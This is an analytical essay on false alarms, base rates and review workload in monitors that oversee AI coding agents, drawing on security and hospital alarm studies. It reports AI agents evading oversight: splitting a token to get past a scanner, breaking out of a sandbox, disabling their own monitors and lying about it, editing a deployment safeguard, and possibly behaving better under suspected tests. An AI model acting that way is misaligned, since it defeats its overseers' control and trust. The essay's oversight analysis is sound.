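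### The price of a false block

If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action means at least one false block in 33% of sessions with 100 checked actions. Anthropic makes this tolerable by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way, not to work around the block. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry, which is far less disruptive than stopping every flagged run would have been for Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent.

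Claude Code turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the session if no user is present. Because of this limit, the false positive rate still matters. An agent doing harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if errors were independent, but an agent that keeps retrying a harmless step the classifier wrongly flags could reach that limit quickly.

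Whether missing 17% of overeager actions is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers it a large improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably worse for people who read every request carefully. Anthropic doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems.

### Manual approval and auto mode in real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for its individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the evidence for the decision, including an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

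It also compares real sessions from May and June 2026. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity grade of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

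These are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. They can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode has a million sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the pipeline flags all 63 in both. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the percentages are 6.3% and 2.4%. The extra auto mode flags could come from sessions in which the classifier had blocked a dangerous attempt. If the pipeline instead flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the comparison would be biased against auto mode.

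Anthropic doesn't describe assigning the two modes at random. People who work on production databases may prefer to approve each command themselves, which would put more high-stakes work in the manual group. A company could avoid both problems by assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions, though it would need a very large sample to find enough serious harm.

The grader may also be biased towards auto mode. Its second scale measures whether the user had requested the action, which the classifier misjudged in most of its misses. If the grader accepts the same weak evidence of consent, it will count some of those misses as harm that the user requested, and the 2.4% won't include them.

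Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May had included at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce a block in 10% of harmless sessions if each had about 26 checked actions. Without a verdict on whether each block was correct, the reported figure is compatible with almost all of them being false alarms.

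The outside firm Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Extra context also reduced false blocks in the experiments with stated permissions, but Anthropic doesn't report how this change affected the false positive rate.

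### Alert counts from OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. A language model, by then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agents' full trajectories, including their reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Staff who were deliberately testing the monitor caused many of the moderate alerts.

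That is an alert rate of at most about one in 10,000 trajectories. Even if all 1,000 moderate alerts were false, the false positive rate for such alerts can't have been much higher than that. The count doesn't show the monitor's precision, which depends on how many alerts the reviewers confirmed. It also doesn't limit the miss rate, because the monitor would have raised the same number of alerts whether it had missed 100 harmful trajectories or 100,000.

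A separate group of researchers used a language model to grade 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from their own work. A second model argued against each verdict of severe misbehaviour. In 1.9% of the public sessions, an agent severely weakened or avoided a check on its work, for instance by merging code that nobody had reviewed. In 1.8%, an agent severely overstated its results, for instance by claiming an approval it never got.

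If OpenAI's trajectories had the same rate of severe monitor evasion as the public collection, ten million of them would contain 190,000 cases, compared with 1,000 alerts from OpenAI's monitor. The agents, tasks and definitions of severity were different, so this gap doesn't show that the monitor missed nearly all of the cases. Even within the public collection, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, perhaps because that user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review. An agent can evade a review only if someone required it, so a company that writes down more rules may see its base rate rise even though its agents behave as they did before.

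The 1.9% also depends on the grader's false positive rate. The researchers checked flagged cases by hand while developing the grading instructions, but if the finished grader still marked one clean session in 100 as severe, about half of the 1.9% would be false positives.

Even a base rate of 1.9% per session is low for a monitor that judges single actions. If each session has 100 checked actions and each bad session contains one bad action, about one action in 5,000 is bad. With auto mode's error rates, about 4% of blocked actions would be bad. This estimate is rough because monitor evasion only partly overlaps with the overeager actions in Anthropic's tests.

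### Monitoring whole trajectories

OpenAI later found that agents could get past checks on single actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one run, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, and it wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get around the scanner. This could also happen under auto mode, since an agent that is allowed to continue after a block may look for a way around it.

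In another run, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It invented a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, and several later record entries built on it. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could make one. Earlier models had given up on submitting publicly.

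Earlier models had produced neither the improvement nor the break-out, so a monitor that used one of those models as its reference could have raised an alarm about either. OpenAI attributes both the break-out and the model's usefulness to persistence.

OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, but gives no error rates. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were low in severity. Because OpenAI chose cases with known misbehaviour, the replay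 provides little evidence about false alarms.

### Flag rates for an old and a new model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' coding agents, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. The monitor then graded each turn from 0 to 4.

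Level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, so assigning it requires judging the agent's aims.

| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
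| 4 | None | None |

When a monitor evaluates content, a new model can improve without triggering more alarms. Here, a more capable model received fewer flags, and the number of serious flags fell by 53%. A divergence monitor with Sol as its reference couldn't have produced that result.

Part of that fall may have occurred because Astra behaved better when it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. The remaining tasks could still include some where a model suspected a test but its reasoning didn't show it. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

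Most of the work of reviewing these alarms would come from the lower levels. A company that gave Astra 50 tasks a day would see a flag of level 3 or higher about once a month, but nearly seven flags a day at levels 1 and 2. If it investigated only the higher-level flags, any real harm graded too low would go unexamined.

Even some of the serious flags are open to dispute. In one, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them straight from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception. The user had asked for the deployment but hadn't told Astra to change the safeguard. Whether the flag was a false alarm depends on whether the user had the authority to waive the rule.

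OpenAI states that level 4 has only ever fired as a false positive or in synthetic tests, so its precision on real work has been zero. Any monitor has zero precision if the behavior it looks for never occurs, so this result doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the monitor. But the record would look the same if agents sometimes did behave that way and the monitor missed it.

### Stopping other people's agents

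With Astra's release, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers who use the model with tools. *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns that it may miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag doesn't establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

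This monitor runs alongside the agent, whereas auto mode's classifier decides before each checked action. An action may therefore be complete before the monitor raises an alarm, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Recovering from a false alarm can also take more than a single retry, because developers who use the model through OpenAI's API can't resume a stopped conversation, and OpenAI tells them not to restart the blocked work automatically. If a false alarm stopped the company's agent six hours into a migration, somebody would have to check what it had done and begin a new conversation from there.

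People who use Astra in OpenAI's own apps have more options. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, they should compare the findings with what they intended, and in some cases they can then let the agent continue. Some users get no detailed explanation, for example if their organisation has arranged for OpenAI to keep none of its data. These users may be unable to tell whether the alarm was false, so their experience can add little to an estimate of precision.

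Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model. The monitor can stop conversations only if the developer's software uses certain methods of preserving context between requests. For other requests to the same interface, it can send an alert but doesn't automatically stop anything. It doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. Two companies with identical agents could therefore report very different numbers of alarms.

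### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its internal coding agents had weakened systems that monitor for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told the user it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI was still trying to determine whether the models followed instructions overzealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

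OpenAI had evidence of how both agents had reasoned but still couldn't establish why they acted as they did. It was easier to tell that they lacked permission, because an instruction not to send chat messages during a search doesn't authorise switching off security alerts. An alarm about the act would have been correct under either explanation, but a reviewer who had to decide whether the agent was misaligned might have dismissed the act as benign.

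The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Runs like these are missing from the monitor's records. If agents that get round safeguards are also more likely to run without a monitor, the recorded rate of misbehaviour will be too low.

### Misses that nobody found

A company can estimate how much harm its monitor misses only by examining sessions that the monitor didn't flag. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 of these sessions contains serious harm, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no serious harm. At ten minutes a session, this would take 5,000 hours, and reviewers would still miss any harm that they can't recognise from a transcript.

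Running two monitors takes less work and still gives an estimate of how many cases go undetected. If one finds 100 confirmed cases, the other finds 80, and 60 of these are the same, then the second monitor caught 60% of the first one's cases. If it catches the same share of all cases, there are about 133 in total. The monitors found 120 between them, so both missed about 13. This works only if the monitors make independent mistakes. Two language models may well overlook the same subtle cases, such as a vague request that both treat as consent, and the estimate would then be too low.

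These alert records also can't show how many alarms a pure divergence monitor would have raised on the same work. OpenAI's simulation has most of what is needed to test this, because it ran an old and a new model from the same 54,218 starting points. For each of Astra's turns, researchers could calculate how much more probable it was under Astra than under Sol, then compare the 34 highest-scoring turns with the 34 the content monitor flagged. People would have to review both sets, because a turn flagged only by the divergence score could be a better solution or a harm the content monitor missed.

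## How many false alarms reviewers can handle

Suppose the coding agent's supplier monitors the agent's work for all its customers, a million trajectories a day. The monitor catches 90% of harmful trajectories and flags 0.4% of harmless ones. If one trajectory in 100,000 is harmful, there are ten harmful ones a day, and the monitor flags nine of them along with about 4,000 harmless ones. Its precision is about 0.2%. Reviewing the alarms at ten minutes each takes about 670 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 80 people.

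Ten minutes per alarm may be too short. *SherAgent* (2026) reports a user study in which security analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert, and a trajectory that runs for hours could take longer to review. The number of alarms is also high by the standards of computer security. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), the median organisation gets about 100 security alerts a day and the largest get close to 1,000, although some reports put the figure well above 10,000.

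The table keeps the monitor and the volume the same and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 4,000 | 0.2% | 670 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% | 680 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 4,000 | 18% | 820 |
| 1 in 50 (2%) | 18,000 | 3,900 | 82% | 3,650 |

At a base rate of 2%, most alarms are real, but there are so many that reviewers have over five times as much work. It's unclear from records of deployed agents which row is realistic. OpenAI's monitor raised at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, while graders found severe evasion of checks in 1.9% of public coding sessions.

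For half the alarms to be real at the lowest base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about nine in a million. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would also be hard, because the supplier would need about 330,000 harmless trajectories without a single false alarm.

A monitor with low precision can still be worth its cost. If a reviewer costs $90 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $15, and finding one real case among 445 alarms costs about $6,700. That is a low price for catching a back door in a bank's software, but a high one for catching a minor harm such as an untidy folder. If the monitor also stops every flagged run, and each wrong stop wastes $500 of work, the cost per real case rises by about $222,000.

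The number of tasks matters just as much. The company in the earlier examples gives its agent only 50 tasks a day, so the same monitor would raise one false alarm every five days. Its engineers could easily review them all, though they would see about 440 false alarms for each real one, and real ones would come about six years apart. Whether a false positive rate is practical therefore depends on the base rate, the number of tasks, the review time and the consequences of a wrong stop.

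A benign upgrade to an agent can suddenly increase reviewers' workload. When Kumar and colleagues gave their desktop agent a stronger planner, the false positive rate tripled. If the same happened to the supplier's monitor, reviewers would get 12,000 false alarms a day, which would take 2,000 hours to check.

### Rates per action and per session

The supplier's 0.4% was a rate per trajectory. Auto mode's 0.4% is a rate per tool call, which is a much weaker standard. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session with 200 checked calls is

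1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

A million such sessions a day would produce about 800,000 false blocks, which would take 133,000 hours to review. If ten of the sessions each contained one harmful call and the monitor caught nine, only about one block in 89,000 would be correct. To limit false blocks to 0.4% of sessions, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one call in 50,000.

But errors probably aren't independent. If false blocks came in runs of four because the agent kept retrying the same step, there would still be 0.8 per session on average, but only about 18% of sessions would have any. A rate per call therefore doesn't determine how many users a monitor interrupts. The supplier would have to count affected sessions.

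### Evidence from computer security

Axelsson considered a similar case, a small computer network that produced a million audit records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, about 20 of the million records would be intrusive. Even if a detector caught all of them, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could have a rate that low while catching even half of the intrusions.

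Axelsson also predicted, but did not measure, that low precision would make people stop caring about alarms even when they had time to investigate every one. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, Axelsson wrote, "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) repeats the argument with data volumes from 2011 and finds that typical false alarm rates would require more than 37,000 analysts on each shift. It also warns that research data sets contain far too many attacks, 40% in one case, which inflates precision.

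Measurements from a working security centre support the arithmetic. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre received about 25,000 alerts a day. Successful attacks caused about 0.01% of them, failed attacks caused 27%, and 24% had no clear explanation. The remaining 49% were practical false alarms, in which a rule correctly matched an activity that turned out to be legitimate, such as a scheduled scan for weaknesses.

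Software dealt with 45% of the alerts automatically, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. At ten minutes each, these would take about 2,300 hours to review. Nine people working eight hours each have 72 hours, enough for about 3% of those remaining alerts.

Even the 0.01% overstates how common real attacks were, because its 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and 1,100 of them came from a single compromised server. That server started scanning other machines at 3:44 in the morning, and an analyst recognised the attack and blocked it at 7:11. Over the longer period from 2018 to 2022, the network alerts missed four of 11 successful attacks. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so other organisations may have different rates. But they show that a monitor can overwhelm its reviewers and still miss a large share of the harm.

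### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors provide better evidence on how people respond, because researchers can watch the staff. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' condition needed no action, compared with 99.0% on an ordinary ward.

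In intensive care, about 76% of alarms accurately reported the patient's condition, but only 13% required action. Better sensors would therefore have removed fewer than a third of the unnecessary alarms. A divergence monitor has the same problem when it correctly detects a harmless change.

Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses who were out of the room took longer to respond when the patient had set off more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue, in which people become less responsive after many useless alarms, could explain this. Another possible explanation is that busy periods produced more alarms and left the nurses less time to answer them. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, and the nurses knew they were being filmed.

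False alarms are similarly common in adult intensive care. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded 2.56 million alarms in 31 days across 77 beds. Experts reviewed 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Of the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

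It is less clear that removing such alarms would restore people's attention. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of false alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after intensive-care nurses began using a manual. But *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows whether reducing unnecessary alarms reduces alarm fatigue. So the supplier couldn't assume that halving its false alarms would make reviewers more careful.

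### An experiment with people who approve commands

Anthropic tested whether people notice one dangerous request among many routine ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers approved or refused Claude Code's commands, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

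Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%) and did equally well in long sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The setting was artificial. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. An engineer with a production database at stake might read more carefully. The testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish.

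Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment gives a catch rate but no false positive rate. The fall from 17% to 5% may also not be due to fatigue, because people who approve everything quickly may reach 50 prompts more often. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 prompts, or whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. It also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default.

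In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone is weak support for Anthropic's inference that many users click through without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. A better sign of fatigue is that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the product to stop asking about shell commands. Users who do this get fewer false alarms but lose the chance to refuse a dangerous command.

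### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this also increases misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same task, and found a consistent trade-off between the two errors. Training a small model on about 150,000 examples mostly helped it recognise misbehaviour similar to those examples.

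Other remedies change what happens after an alarm. The table applies four of them to the supplier's monitor at a base rate of one in 100,000.

| Procedure | Alarms reviewed a day | Real cases among them | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 4,009 | 9 | 670 |
| Let an AI agent check alarms first | 1,070 | 8.7 | 180 |
| Review only the highest severity level | 406 | 6 | 68 |
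| Review a random tenth | 401 | 0.9 | 67 |
| Wait for a second flag on the same run | 24 | 8.1 | 4 |

The second row uses error rates from *SIR-Bench* (2026), which tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The agent rejected 73.4% of false alarms and wrongly dismissed 14 of 475 real alerts. At these rates, the supplier would save almost three-quarters of its reviewers' time but miss a real case about every four days. Precision would still be below 1%. The agent missed 6% of the attacks that exploited misconfigured systems but less than 1% of password-guessing attacks, so the share of real cases missed would depend on the kind of harm. A harmful run may also continue while the agent investigates, unless the supplier pauses it. Auto mode's second stage similarly reduces false alarms but misses some real cases.

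The table assumes that the highest severity level contains a tenth of the false alarms and two-thirds of the real ones. The other three real alarms would wait among 3,600 false ones that nobody had time to read. People give priority to severe alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff at three Swedish hospitals confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132. As alarms became more frequent, the delay grew much faster for the less severe ones. Part of the gap may exist because less severe alarms go silent by themselves if the patient recovers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* warns that analysts who skim by severity create blind spots for skilled attackers. An agent that was hiding its actions could likewise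 try to keep each one below the severity level that people review.

Random sampling keeps the workload fixed and gives an unbiased estimate of precision, but a one-in-ten sample misses nine-tenths of the real cases the monitor flagged. Sampling works much better for harm that repeats. If a new version left the same back door in 50 flagged runs, a one-in-ten sample would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. The supplier could then search the remaining runs for the same fault.

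Waiting for a second flag looks best in the table because the calculation assumes that the monitor checks each run twice and that its errors are independent. If it flags the same harmless behaviour both times, waiting removes no false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring them all. For an agent, waiting is reasonable if the harm builds up gradually, but if the first flagged action deletes a database, the second flag may come too late.

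Grouping repeated alarms saves work when many have the same cause. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that security rules that don't limit repeated alerts cause significantly more work for analysts. At the supercomputing centre, however, the monitoring software grouped scans from one attacker into a single alert and left out the list of targets. Yang, Chen and colleagues could identify the target for only about half of the alerts until they searched separate connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years. A reviewer who opened only one example from a group of agent alarms could miss a harmful run in the same way. Grouping also saves little work when the behaviour is new. In the data behind *SherAgent*, more than half of the alerts were of a kind that hadn't occurred before.

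Silencing a repeated alarm altogether is riskier, because people seldom reverse the decision. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Many were easy to exploit. Of the exceptions that depended on a file's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any program given a suitable filename. An old exception isn't necessarily a mistake, but if the company stops alarms about edits to deployment scripts after 50 harmless ones, it won't get an alarm when version 3 makes a harmful edit. An expiry date on each exception would force somebody to review it, though some false alarms would recur.

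Automatic responses that do little harm when they are wrong can keep alerts out of the review queue. If a monitor blocks a single action and asks the agent to find another way, a false alarm may waste 30 seconds of computing time. The supplier's 4,000 false alarms would then waste about 33 hours of computing time and need no human review. The supercomputing centre accepted many errors of this kind. Its software automatically blocked the source of some alerts, and nearly two-fifths of those alerts turned out to come from harmless activity. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if each block ended a six-hour migration. An automatic response also means that nobody is watching if an agent gets around the block, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split an access token in two to get past a scanner.
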